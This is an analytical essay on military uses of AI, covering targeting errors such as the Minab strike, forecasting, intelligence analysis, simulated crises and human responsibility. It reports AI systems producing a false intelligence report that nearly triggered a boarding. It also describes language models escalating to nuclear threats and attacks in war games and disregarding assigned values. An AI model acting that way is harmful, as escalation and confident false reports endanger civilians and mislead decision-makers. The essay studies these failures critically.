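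More time might have helped, because anyone who looked at a recent satellite image could have seen the playground. But nobody used the analyst's correction for more than six years, most of them before the rush to war. Based on the reported facts, the speed that Maven made possible probably removed one of the last chances to catch an error that people had made and then failed to fix.

The Minab strike was mainly a failure of prediction, because the military misidentified the building. Nothing published suggests that an officer knew it was a school and decided that the children's deaths were acceptable. But somebody had to decide, if only by default, that an old database entry was enough evidence to fire a missile, which is the kind of value judgment Rudner described.

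Palantir has since added a function that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that people missed. Some targeting experts want software to compare targets automatically with public services such as Google Maps, The Decoder reports. Such a check might well have identified the school, so better prediction could prevent some of these deaths. But better prediction would also give staff more reason to assume that an unflagged target is safe to strike.

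The Pentagon is considering restoring part of the civilian-harm programme and has been developing an AI assistant to speed up its civilian-harm assessments. A general from outside Central Command submitted a first version of the investigation in April, according to lawmakers cited by Egypt Independent, and Central Command kept it. An official told KEYT that the failures went back years and needed more examination. The findings were still secret in late November, so outsiders can't tell what Central Command has changed in its procedures.

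### The military's case

Supporters argue that these systems make attacks more accurate and leave people in charge. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March that AI tools help leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". A Palantir spokesperson called Maven critical to protecting civilians in war.

People make terrible mistakes without AI. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The Navy's inquiry found that the ship's computer had correctly recorded the aircraft climbing, while crew members under stress reported that it was descending towards them. A system that checked the crew's beliefs against the data could have saved the people on board. Similarly, a system that noticed a child walking into the area of a planned strike could save the child's life.

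Accuracy has two meanings in this debate. A weapon is accurate if it hits the point the attacker aimed at, and targeting is accurate if that point is what the attacker believes it to be. The missiles that hit the school in Minab were accurate only in the first sense. Better guidance protects people near a real target, but not people whose own building is on the target list by mistake.

Pentagon data from 2024, cited by Air Force Times, showed that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In conditions such as bad weather, Maven was correct less than 30% of the time. Image recognition has improved since then. The figures also compare Maven with analysts working separately, while the military's claim is about officers who use it. Software that makes more mistakes than analysts could still help if it searches far more footage and people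 check what it finds.

Testing that claim would require comparing strikes with and without the software, including how often each killed civilians. The military has the records to do this. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, tells O'Connor (2026) that checking the result afterwards matters more than whether a human or a machine decides. In his experience, civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and AI that copies existing practice can make the same errors faster.

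People formally remain in charge, since an officer approves each strike. Witnesses told Congress in September that approval alone may not be enough (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes how AI moves parts of targeting, including elements of judgment, into the system. An officer who reviews a file from Maven can reject the target it shows her, but she is much less able to notice that the software ranked that target above a dozen safer ones or left out a fact that would have changed her mind.

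Higher-level supervision has also been limited. The Pentagon office that oversees the military's responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, the month the war began, according to Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*.

### Civilian deaths in Somalia

Airwars tried to test the claim about accuracy using an older campaign. Maven's image recognition arrived in Somalia in December 2017, and Airwars compared its own records for the two years before and after that date. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the figures.

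| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly harmed civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Deaths more than tripled because there were more strikes and the average strike killed more civilians. If deaths per strike had stayed at 0.39, the 153 later strikes would have killed about 60 people. The larger number of strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher rate per strike for the other 19.

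Maven could have contributed to the increases in strikes and in deaths per strike, since the project was meant to find more targets and speed up attacks. But in 2017 the Trump administration also declared part of Somalia an area of active hostilities and relaxed a requirement of near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. It let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. Any of these changes could have caused both increases without any AI.

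The comparison can't separate these causes. Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed, and that the Pentagon's secrecy about which strikes used AI makes firm conclusions almost impossible. A better test would compare strikes that used Maven with strikes that did not, in the same months and under the same rules. Another would look at a country where the rules changed in the same way but Maven was not introduced.

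The figures are evidence against the military's claim in its simplest form, that introducing the software is enough to reduce civilian deaths. They are compatible with a more modest claim, that even more people might have died under the relaxed rules without Maven. The early models were also poor. Their detection accuracy in unfamiliar terrain was below 30% and sometimes below 10%, according to Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, though those figures may not apply to Somalia, where much of the training footage came from.

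### How much time was left for judgment

A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. That figure alone doesn't show how long anyone thought about each target, because many people work at once. The time available for each review is

(reviewers × minutes each one works) ÷ (targets × reviews per target).

Suppose 100 people each work for 12 hours, and each of the 1,000 targets needs four reviews, by an analyst, a weapons planner, a lawyer and a commander. They have 100 × 720 ÷ (1,000 × 4) = 18 minutes for each review. If a single commander has to approve all 1,000 targets in a day, she has 86 seconds for each, even if she works all 24 hours. The numbers of staff and reviews are invented, since the Pentagon has not published the real ones. Planners had probably prepared some of the targets well before the war, which would have given them more time. But Bloomberg's sources said the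 order for such a large attack came only in the last days of February, and that staff had far less time to finalise targets than in earlier conflicts.

An officer who spent 20 seconds on each of the 37,000 people whom Lavender reportedly marked would finish in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. In *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), Emelia Probasco describes how about 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven in exercises to do the targeting work that had taken more than 2,000 people during the Iraq war. The corps wanted to reach 1,000 decisions an hour, which would give each of the 20 people 72 seconds per decision.

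A person with one minute to review a target can sometimes confirm that an object in an open field is a tank, but can't find out whether a building is still used as it was ten years ago, or weigh the deaths of a family against the value of killing one man. Either a rule, such as Lavender's reported limits on civilian deaths, settles these questions beforehand, or nobody considers them.

An army can also estimate how much staff time it needs to check targets. Suppose that 5 of 1,000 targets are actually civilian buildings, and that a 20-minute check of recent images and public maps would catch 4 of them. Checking all 1,000 would take about 333 hours, or one 12-hour shift for 28 people. If the army can't spare them, it can delay the less urgent strikes. Whoever sets the pace of the campaign therefore weighs a day's delay against four buildings full of civilians before the review begins.

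The benefit of faster targeting is also uncertain. O'Connor reports that American and Israeli forces had struck 13,000 targets by the end of the first month. In July, Cooper told Washington that the list of targets in Iran "had been mostly exhausted". In late November, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and ships in the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with military victory. He said targeting systems produce as many potential targets as possible but don't address whether more strikes lead to strategic success.

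Goldfarb and Lindsay expected this kind of judgment to become more valuable as prediction became easier. The Iran war suggests that an army can acquire the predictions without exercising the judgment. We can't tell from the war what a slower campaign would have achieved, and Iran might have held out against that too. But a force that has nearly run out of targets while its enemy keeps fighting has good reason to doubt that the number of targets struck was a useful measure of progress.

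## Evidence from intelligence and decisions to go to war

Before a government goes to war, intelligence agencies estimate what other states can do and what they intend, and political leaders decide whether the danger or the possible gain justifies fighting. The work seems to divide into prediction and judgment, but governments have few wars to learn from, whereas courts and hospitals have thousands of similar cases.

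### Why wars are hard to predict

In September 1962, American intelligence agencies judged it unlikely that the Soviet Union would station nuclear missiles in Cuba, largely because Soviet leaders had never, as far as the agencies knew, taken such a risk abroad. Their forecast was based on past behaviour, as a statistical model's would be, but the first missiles had already arrived.

Because wars are rare, even a good model raises mostly false alarms. Suppose 10 of 1,000 international crises end in war, and a model flags 9 of those 10 but also 5% of the others. It would flag about 50 crises that end peacefully, so a flagged crisis would have only about a 15% chance of ending in war. A government could lower the false alarm rate by making the model less sensitive, but the model would then miss more wars. The government would also need many comparable crises to estimate these rates, and a crisis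 in 1914 may not be comparable with one in 2026.

Opponents also deceive, a problem that software for detecting tumours doesn't face, because tumours don't change their appearance in response to it. Soviet officials assured Washington that the weapons going to Cuba were defensive. In January 2022, American officials treated the movement of blood supplies towards Ukraine as a sign that Russia might really invade, but a state that knows its enemy is watching for blood supplies can move some as a bluff.

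Sometimes a leader's intention can't be discovered because the leader hasn't decided yet. On 18 February 2022, six days before the invasion of Ukraine, President Biden said he was convinced that Vladimir Putin had decided to attack. Until then, American officials had repeatedly said that they didn't think Putin had made a final decision. If they were right, even perfect knowledge of his thinking in October 2021 would have shown only that he was considering a war.

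A warning can also prevent the event it predicts. If a government reinforces its border in response and the attacker gives up, the forecast looks like a false alarm, and nobody can confirm whether the attack would otherwise have happened.

### Machines against human forecasters

Human experts are a low standard to compare machines against. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected political predictions from 284 experts over two decades and found that on average they did little better than simple rules, such as assuming that current trends would continue. In later tournaments funded by an American intelligence research agency, he identified a small group of "superforecasters" who did much better year after year and who are the usual benchmark for machines.

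Researchers generally compare forecasters by their Brier score, which is the average of

(forecast − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported results from ForecastBench, its continuing test of language models. Superforecasters scored 0.081, and the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. The institute's trend line put the models level with superforecasters in about November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028.

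Much stronger models have appeared since, so the gap has probably narrowed and may have closed. But a trend line is weaker evidence than a test of today's models, and ForecastBench mixes questions about conflict with questions about other topics, such as share prices.

A forecaster can also have a good average score despite a disastrous miss. Suppose two forecasters answer 200 questions identically, except that one gives a 1% chance to a war that breaks out and the other gives it 100%. That miss adds only 0.005 to the first forecaster's Brier score, a quarter of the gap between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters. Yet a government might care more about that question than about the other 199. Matching superforecasters' average score would therefore be good evidence that models can help with routine political forecasting, but much weaker evidence that they can warn of surprise attacks.

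Governments could run a more relevant comparison themselves. Britain has held a forecasting tournament, Cosmic Bazaar, in which 1,300 civil servants answered questions such as whether China would invade Taiwan. Giving models the same questions at the same time would show how their forecasts compare with the civil servants' on subjects intelligence agencies care about.

### A company's claim to have predicted the invasion of Ukraine

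Rhombus Power has sold predictive AI to the American military and intelligence agencies. According to Fortune (2024), the company used generative AI to predict the invasion of Ukraine four months in advance with 80% certainty. Its chief executive, Anshu Roy, told Ukraine's defence minister that the forecast was "accurate within 12 hours". Rhombus also said it had predicted North Korean missile launches, Iranian attacks and clashes on the China-India border, often weeks ahead.

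In October 2026 the news division of the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), an American watchdog, published an investigation of these claims, *How DOD Insiders Opened Doors for a Firm Selling ‘Predictive’ AI*. It draws on emails, military assessments, government officials and former employees, and reports that Rhombus often failed to deliver what it advertised. Retired generals and former defence officials had recommended the company and introduced Roy to commanders. Staff in at least one military command believed Rhombus was using such relationships to cover up product failures. A former Rhombus vice president has accused the company in a lawsuit of mishandling classified information to "falsely inflate" what its products for foreign buyers could do. Rhombus says an outside law firm found no evidence for his allegations.

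The investigation does not establish that the Ukraine forecast was false, but one correct forecast is poor evidence of skill. Suppose a company gives an 80% chance to each of five invasions, and one of them happens. The company could truthfully advertise that it predicted that invasion, but its Brier score would be (0.04 + 4 × 0.64) ÷ 5 = 0.52, far worse than the 0.16 it would have scored by saying 20% every time.

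In late October 2021, four months before the invasion, American officials could already see Russian troops gathering. Within days the director of the CIA flew to Moscow to warn Putin against attacking. A buyer would therefore need to know how much the forecast added to what analysts already believed, and to see a dated list of every forecast the company made, including the wrong ones.

### Analysts who work with machines

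In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an American intelligence report identified a Chinese ship in the Middle East as carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), a CNN article based on unnamed sources, describes how the military prepared to intercept the ship. Armed troops were getting ready to board and military aircraft were in the air, according to the CNN passages in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). Officials then checked the report more closely and discovered that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo. One source said the report had "almost started a war".

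Wilkins (2026) explains in *US Military Nearly Started World War III* that the analyst used AI twice, first to find out what the ship was carrying and then to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report. The second step may have done as much damage as the first. An officer might doubt an answer in a chat window, but the same claim in a familiar format looks like the work of a trained analyst who has checked the sources. The analyst used AI to produce finished intelligence, whereas SCSP, an American think tank, proposes in *AI For Strategic Warning* (2025) that models supply data points for analysts.

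Like the strike on the school in Minab, this was a failure of prediction, because the mistake concerned a fact about the present. Somebody also judged the evidence good enough to risk a clash with China. Human checking caught the mistake, but only just before the planned boarding.

There is little research on intelligence analysts. In a 2022 study for the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, Anna Knack, Richard Carter and Alexander Babuta found that analysts treat a model's output differently depending on how urgent the task is and how well the model has performed for them before. They also raised the idea of software that presents counterarguments to the analyst. A second Turing study, commissioned by Britain's Joint Intelligence Organisation and the signals agency GCHQ in 2024, recommended training for analysts and short expert briefings before important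 meetings that depend on AI-derived intelligence. Both studies help explain what analysts need, but neither measured whether analysts made better assessments with a machine.

Two experiments that Christopher Whyte published in 2023 came closer to measuring decisions, by testing how security professionals respond to AI in a cyber conflict. Those with technical expertise were better at judging how credible and useful an AI's input was. But when they believed that a person had also helped produce the input, this advantage shrank and they became willing to act on less information. A human check may therefore make the next person less careful, which could help to explain how the report about the Chinese ship got so far. The experiments used invented scenarios, and agencies seldom publish comparisons of real assessments made with and without AI.

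### Machines and the decision to fight

Most research on military AI concerns weapons and targets. *Computer says, “war”* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) introduces a special issue of *Cambridge Forum on AI: Law and Governance* about the earlier decision to start a war. The editors expect existing AI to affect this decision in two ways. Decision-support systems could advise leaders, and automated defences could start a war without anyone choosing it, for example if underwater drones from two navies clashed or software responded to a cyberattack by itself. In the second case, people would have exercised their judgment only when they wrote the system's rules.

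Erskine and Miller are especially worried that leaders will mistake fluent text for moral deliberation. They argue that language models only imitate reasoning and cannot seek the truth, so even their correct answers are made up. Their warning against trusting a confident tone is reasonable, but how a model produces forecasts doesn't determine how often they are right. Anyone with enough recorded outcomes can measure the forecasts' accuracy by comparing the two.

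One article in the special issue, on automation bias and groupthink, goes further and argues that human moral judgment is essential where feeling and morality inform a decision, because machines are good at prediction but not at judgment. It cites Basuchoudhary for that contrast, who assumed it in an economic argument. The article also says that AI can't fully grasp how a nation's history and institutions shape its view of its enemies, can't weigh future consequences, and can't feel dread or impatience. The claim about consequences is doubtful now that language models routinely compare the results of different policies. The point about dread is stronger, but the article doesn't test whether leaders who feel dread make better decisions about war.

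Its practical proposals don't depend on the claim that feeling improves people's judgment, since people need to catch a machine's errors either way. It recommends education, organised challenge and institutions that support both, but doesn't test these remedies, and evidence from elsewhere is mixed.

*Education* would teach leaders and analysts how gaps in training data affect a model's advice, and let them practice with the system they will use. The article suggests role-playing games and specially written fiction, which armed forces already use in training, but acknowledges that trained analysts may become overconfident or complacent. AI training did not protect the doctors in Pakistan from planted errors, and lessons on automation bias only partly helped the students in the flight simulator. Whyte's results are more encouraging about technical expertise, but that probably takes longer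 to acquire than a short course allows.

*Organised challenge* means giving someone the job of attacking an assessment. Like an override, it helps only if it corrects more answers than it makes wrong. Britain's defence ministry wrote a guide to the practice after the official inquiry into the Iraq war criticised groupthink. The article also describes an American research programme to build AI that finds weaknesses in analysts' reports, and suggests using one system to challenge another. Its historical example is Team B, a group of outside experts who challenged the CIA's estimates of Soviet military power in 1976 and led the agency to revise them. But Team B exaggerated several Soviet capabilities, and treated the lack of evidence for a new Soviet submarine-detection system as a sign that one might exist. Similarly, a Pentagon office promoted its own intelligence on Iraq and al-Qaeda before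 the Iraq war, and in 2007 its former head defended this as healthy criticism of the CIA.

*Institutions* would make it routine to challenge plans and assessments. Senior leaders would have to welcome these challenges, and red teams, the groups assigned to make them, would need enough independence to disagree and enough access to be heard. Records would show who used AI at each stage, which could have exposed the origin of the ship report much earlier. Allies who share intelligence could provide another check, because a government that trusts an AI system less may hesitate to join a war based on its output.

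Agencies could test this in exercises. They could plant errors in some machine assessments and randomly assign a challenger to half the teams. They could then count both the errors each team caught and the correct assessments it rejected, because counting only the caught errors would favor the most suspicious teams.

### Seeing an opponent's fear

In a crisis, each side may prepare for war out of fear and mistake the other's preparations for aggression. Marcus Holmes and Nicholas Wheeler argued in 2024 that AI could help leaders avoid this mistake. According to Scimex's *Could AI help us navigate a nuclear missile crisis?*, they think its unemotional analysis can help leaders identify an opponent's possible motives. They want AI to complement human judgment, not replace it, because a machine can't experience fear or trust.

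The Cuban missile crisis suggests what such help might look like. On 27 October 1962, President Kennedy doubted that negotiation would get the missiles out of Cuba. Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow who knew the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev well, thought Khrushchev might withdraw them if he could say he had saved Cuba from invasion. The next day Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles, after Kennedy offered not to invade Cuba and, secretly, to withdraw American missiles from Turkey.

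Thompson's insight was a prediction about Khrushchev's feelings. A machine might make the same prediction without feeling anything itself, including the anger that most respondents in an American military survey expected to feel after an attack. But a leader who knows that an opponent is frightened must still decide what to do about it. Kennedy could have used the knowledge to offer Khrushchev a way out or to press him harder. Holmes and Wheeler's proposal therefore gives the machine part of what people call empathy, understanding another person's state of mind, and leaves concern for that person to the leader.

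AI in early-warning and surveillance systems might also give leaders longer to decide, and Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) points out that this could greatly reduce the risk of accidental escalation. Petrov had only minutes to decide. The difficulty is again a lack of data. Paul Scharre, a specialist in military AI, told Breaking Defense (2025) that he would expect AI to "fail catastrophically" in a nuclear crisis because there have been no nuclear wars to learn from. His view that AI can't adapt to new situations is too strong for the models of late 2026, but there is still no record of nuclear wars against which to check a model's advice or a person's judgment.

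In *GenAI and Synthetic Foresight at the Brink*, the main reply to Holmes and Wheeler, Johnson thinks that machine-generated text may shape what leaders can imagine. Planners have long prepared for surprises using scenarios they knew were invented. A model can produce hundreds of detailed scenarios, perhaps with probabilities attached, and leaders may begin to read them as forecasts. If many of them show China answering American naval movements with a nuclear strike, planners could come to see that response as normal and raise their own alert level. China might then take the higher alert as preparation for an attack, and the invented scenarios would help cause the crisis they described.

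Psychologists have found a simple version of the first step in Johnson's argument. In a 1978 experiment, John Carroll asked people to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the 1976 presidential election, and they then thought the victory they had imagined was more likely. Imagining an outcome in this way affects people's predictions more than their values. A leader who overestimates the chance of an attack may order a first strike without caring any less about the people it would kill. It is uncertain whether machine-written scenarios have this effect on officials who know a machine wrote them, and the later steps in the argument are even harder to test.

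His argument and Holmes and Wheeler's can both be right, since a system that offers one alarming story would probably affect leaders differently from one that offers four explanations of an opponent's behaviour. The effect also depends on the leader. In *Foxes And Hedgehogs In Human-Machine Nuclear Decision-Making*, Johnson (2026) borrows Tetlock's distinction between flexible thinkers, who reason in probabilities, and thinkers who hold to one doctrine. He suggests that the two types will trust, question and override the same advice differently. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* similarly argues that AI mainly affects how people think about escalation, rather than making launch decisions itself.

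### War games played by language models

In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues studied how language models behave in a crisis by having them lead eight invented countries, with copies of the same model running all eight in each game. Over 14 turns, the models could negotiate, trade, build up their forces, invade or use nuclear weapons. All five models tested escalated at times, often suddenly, and they tended to start arms races. A few games included nuclear attacks. The most violent model was a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training, which gave "We have it! Let's use it!" as its justification for one nuclear attack.

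No people played that game, so it couldn't show whether the models were more warlike than human leaders. Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with 214 national security experts, who worked in teams through a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Models simulating the same teams agreed with the experts on much of the overall strategy but could be more aggressive. The models' choices also hardly changed when the researchers described every player as a strict pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath. This suggests that a model told to follow a government's values might not apply them.

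In simulated crises, newer models threatened to use nuclear weapons more often than they used them. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure* describes 21 such crises between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. At least one side made nuclear threats or similar signals in every game, and both sides did in 95% of them. The models used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and meant for the battlefield, less often, and full-scale nuclear war was rare. Threats may be a sensible way to deter an attack, so their frequency alone is not evidence of poor judgment. Developers have since released stronger models than these three.

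Researchers also disagree about why models escalate. Johnson thinks their training text is partly responsible, because scholars write far more about how wars start than about crises that end quietly. The format of a war game may also encourage dramatic moves. People who believe moral decisions need feeling might blame models' lack of dread, although human players aren't in danger during a war game either. A 2026 War on the Rocks article on the subject by Dustin League and William Dawson is titled "Where Does AI Escalation Come From? We Don't Know." Researchers could separate some of these causes by giving people and models the same game, then changing the training text or the rules one at a time.

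Playing a president is also different from advising one. The model in *The Prompt War* put victory ahead of limiting humanitarian harm, but such advice affects people only if a government acts on it. In a simulated Taiwan crisis that the Carnegie Endowment hosted in 2024, the people playing leaders delayed decisions while they examined the reasoning behind the AI's recommendations. Johnson considers such delay dangerous because commanders need to act quickly. With the Chinese ship, a longer delay would have given officials more time to find the error before the troops were ready to board.

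## Who is responsible for a shared decision

If American troops had boarded the Chinese ship because of a chatbot's mistake and people had died, the public would have wanted to hold someone responsible. A chatbot can't resign, go to prison or make amends to a sailor's family. Many people therefore conclude that a person has to make grave decisions, even if a machine would make them just as well.

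This argument doesn't depend on machines being inaccurate or unfeeling, so better models don't weaken it. But its premises show only that a person must be answerable, not that a person must decide each case, as it concludes. A minister answers for thousands of decisions that officials make without her, and a hospital pays compensation when a faulty machine gives a patient too much radiation. Requiring a judge at every bail hearing needs the further premise that the court owes the defendant an answer from a person who considered his case and could have decided otherwise. That premise is plausible when someone's liberty is at stake, but less plausible when the decision is how to set a dialysis machine.

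Having a person make the decision so that someone can be blamed harms other people if that person makes more mistakes than the machine. Defenders of this arrangement can reply that an organisation has less reason to correct its mistakes when nobody has to answer for them.

### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that sometimes nobody can fairly be held responsible for what a machine does, a problem he called a responsibility gap. People normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because that person could predict and control its behaviour. With a machine that learns from experience, he thought, nobody may have enough control to deserve the blame.

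Robert Sparrow applied the idea to autonomous weapons in 2007. He imagined one that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The programmers could not have predicted the attack and may have warned the army of the risk. The commander did not choose the target. Punishing the weapon would be pointless, because it can't suffer. Sparrow believed that a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death, so he concluded that armies should not use such weapons.

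Unlike a machine that acts by itself, a decision-support system leaves a person to approve the action, but that approval can still leave a gap in responsibility. *The Guilty (Silicon) Mind* (Walker-Munro and Assaad, 2022) gives the example of a pilot who attacks a convoy because sensor drones have identified the vehicles as military targets. The drones have misread their data, and the vehicles are full of refugees. The pilot chose to fire, but he could not have known about the drones' error.

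One answer is that several people share the responsibility. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) cites an analysis that divides the path to an attack into 24 stages, starting with the political decision to go to war. In a drone attack, for example, the developers may have tested the drones only in deserts, the commander may have sent them to a city, and the pilot may have ignored a child's bicycle on one of the roofs. Sharing responsibility doesn't necessarily make each person less responsible, since two people who rob a bank together are both guilty of the whole robbery.

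Sharing responsibility works less well when everyone has behaved reasonably. Suppose the developers reported honestly that the drones misidentify one vehicle in 200, the commander had good reason to accept that rate, and the pilot saw nothing odd. Nobody would then deserve punishment for the refugees' deaths. The law can still make the state pay compensation without proof of fault, and an inquiry can explain what happened. Those measures cover much of what people mean by answering for a decision, but the families may also want someone to blame.

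Another reply, proposed by Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens in 2015, is that a person of high standing could agree in advance to take the blame for whatever an autonomous weapon does. She would have a strong reason to demand thorough testing before she agreed. But agreeing would not give her any more control over the weapon, so critics can say that she has only volunteered to be a scapegoat.

Advance responsibility is more convincing when the person also makes the moral decision in advance. Van Diggelen and colleagues point out that nobody thinks a guided torpedo makes a moral decision when it hits the ship its crew aimed at. A naval mine that explodes when it recognises a certain engine sound is harder to classify, and an unmanned boat that attacks whatever it considers a threat is harder still. People who decide early have more time to think but know less about the situation. An officer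 who programs the mine in March can consider carefully which ships it should attack, but she can't know that one of them will be carrying refugees in June.

### Moral crumple zones

In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed when a system they had little control over fails. Taking the blame protects the system and its makers, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside.

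One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the confused crew stalled the aircraft. Pilots who rely on an autopilot get little practice at flying by hand at high altitude, yet they have to take over when something has already gone wrong. She argued that public accounts concentrated on the pilots' errors and included too little about the automation.

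The nearest person may also be partly at fault. In 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road with her bicycle. The software had detected her more than five seconds earlier but never recognised her as a pedestrian. The safety driver had been streaming a television show on her phone. She pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation, while prosecutors did not charge Uber. Accident investigators blamed the driver's inattention but also criticised the company's safety culture. The driver should have been watching, but people are bad at watching a road for hours while a car drives itself, and Uber had given that job to one person.

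People can also shift blame to the machine. Kentucky's judges may have followed lenient recommendations partly because they could blame the tool if a decision turned out badly. Who gets blamed seems to depend more on who has the power to deflect blame than on who controlled the decision.

### When an approval makes someone responsible

It is fair to hold a person responsible for approving a machine's recommendation if she knows enough to judge it, has time to do so, can refuse without being punished, and has the authority to change what happens next. Van Diggelen and colleagues set similar conditions, including enough time and information, and say that designers must not give people an impossible task. The table applies the four conditions to a doctor whose software advises sending home a patient with chest pain, and to an officer who approves targets in a fast campaign.

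| | Doctor | Officer |
|---|---|---|
| **Knowledge** | Can examine the patient and order another test | Sees a file that software has assembled, and can't visit the building |
| **Time** | Can keep the patient in overnight | May have a minute or two |
| **Ability to refuse** | Can reject the advice, perhaps with a written reason | Can reject one target, but may face pressure to approve enough of them by morning |
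| **Authority** | Decides whether the patient goes home | May not be able to delay the attack or order new images |

The doctor usually meets all four conditions, so if she sends the patient home without examining him and he dies, she can't blame the software. She is less responsible if the hospital gives her four minutes per patient and has no free beds. The officer would be as responsible as the doctor usually is if she had a day to examine one building and the power to postpone the strike.

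When a condition is missing, much of the responsibility belongs to whoever removed it. That could be the commander who set the pace or, in the case of the Minab school, the officials who cut the staff meant to prevent civilian harm. The officer is still responsible for giving a false assurance if she knows she can't check the files but signs them as though she had.

Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, warns that a person at the end of the process can be "ornamental", appearing to control the decision without affecting it. She also objects to treating people and machines as separate parties with fixed strengths, because working with a machine changes how people decide. If she is right, an organisation has to watch how its officers work with the software to establish that they are responsible, because checking their qualifications can't show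 this.

### What the public accepts

A well-informed, accurate decision may still lack legitimacy if the people subject to it don't accept that a machine should make it. *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) reports nine studies of such attitudes in the United States and Canada. In most of the studies, some participants read about a person making a decision and others read about a computer making the same one. They then rated from 1 to 5 how acceptable it was for that person or computer to make the decision.

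| Decision | People recruited | Rating for a person | Rating for a computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | 242 | 4.33 | 2.80 |
| Parole | 241 | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| Risky surgery on a child, who dies | 240 | 2.81 | 1.91 |
| The same surgery, which succeeds | 239 | 3.43 | 2.71 |
| A drone strike that misses a terrorist and kills four children | 242 | 2.97 | 1.69 |

People preferred a human decision-maker even when the surgery succeeded, so fear of bad outcomes doesn't fully explain their answers. The drone story described the computer as "totally lacking in emotional compassion", which could have prejudiced readers, but the result was almost the same in a version without it.

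Participants thought the computers were less able to think and much less able to feel, and the statistical analysis suggests that these beliefs explain part of the aversion. When a medical computer spoke with an expressive voice and said that it had emotions, people still rated its capacity for feeling at only 1.95 out of 5, and they did not find its decisions significantly more acceptable. The study therefore can't show how people would react to a machine they believed could feel.

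Accuracy affected people's choices when they could compare the doctor with the computer. When both succeeded 75% of the time, 7% of participants chose the computer to make the decision about surgery, but 72% chose it when it succeeded 95% of the time. In another study, where each person read about only one decision-maker, a higher success rate made no clear difference.

Of 100 people Bigman and Gray surveyed, 64 wanted a doctor to decide with a computer's advice, 32 wanted the doctor to decide alone and 4 wanted the computer to decide alone. Bigman and Gray did not test decisions without moral content, so the aversion to letting computers decide may not be specific to moral decisions.

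Later research suggests that the aversion persisted after chatbots arrived. In four studies with 2,604 people, published in 2025, Simon Myers and Jim Everett found that people trusted moral advice less when it came from an AI. Even those who agreed with the AI's advice expected to disagree with it more often in future than with a human adviser. Yet Americans who didn't know the source rated GPT-4's moral reasoning above other people's, and in the trolley experiments ChatGPT's advice influenced people about as much when they were told it came from ChatGPT as when they weren't. People may therefore object to machines as moral authorities and still be influenced by them. None of these studies repeated Bigman and Gray's scenarios, so they can't show how much the ratings have changed since 2018.

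### What the rules require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is the most detailed general rule on human oversight. Its current wording, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it, and "remain aware" of automation bias. For some systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though the law allows exceptions for police and border control.

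The article doesn't apply yet. It was due to take effect in August 2026, but an amendment postponed it. The amendment came into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Under the new dates in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act lists as high-risk, including some in criminal justice, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, including many medical devices. The rules were delayed partly because the European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that companies need. The Act exempts military systems, so it will not protect the officer in the table.

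Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe the Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias, but they doubt that awareness of the bias is enough. The flight simulator experiments support this doubt. The developer must make awareness possible, but the bias occurs in the organisation that uses the system, where workload and management can contribute to it. It would also be hard to prove in court that a particular official had relied too much on a machine, because often nobody knows what the right decision would have been. Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards to refer to current research on how people use AI.

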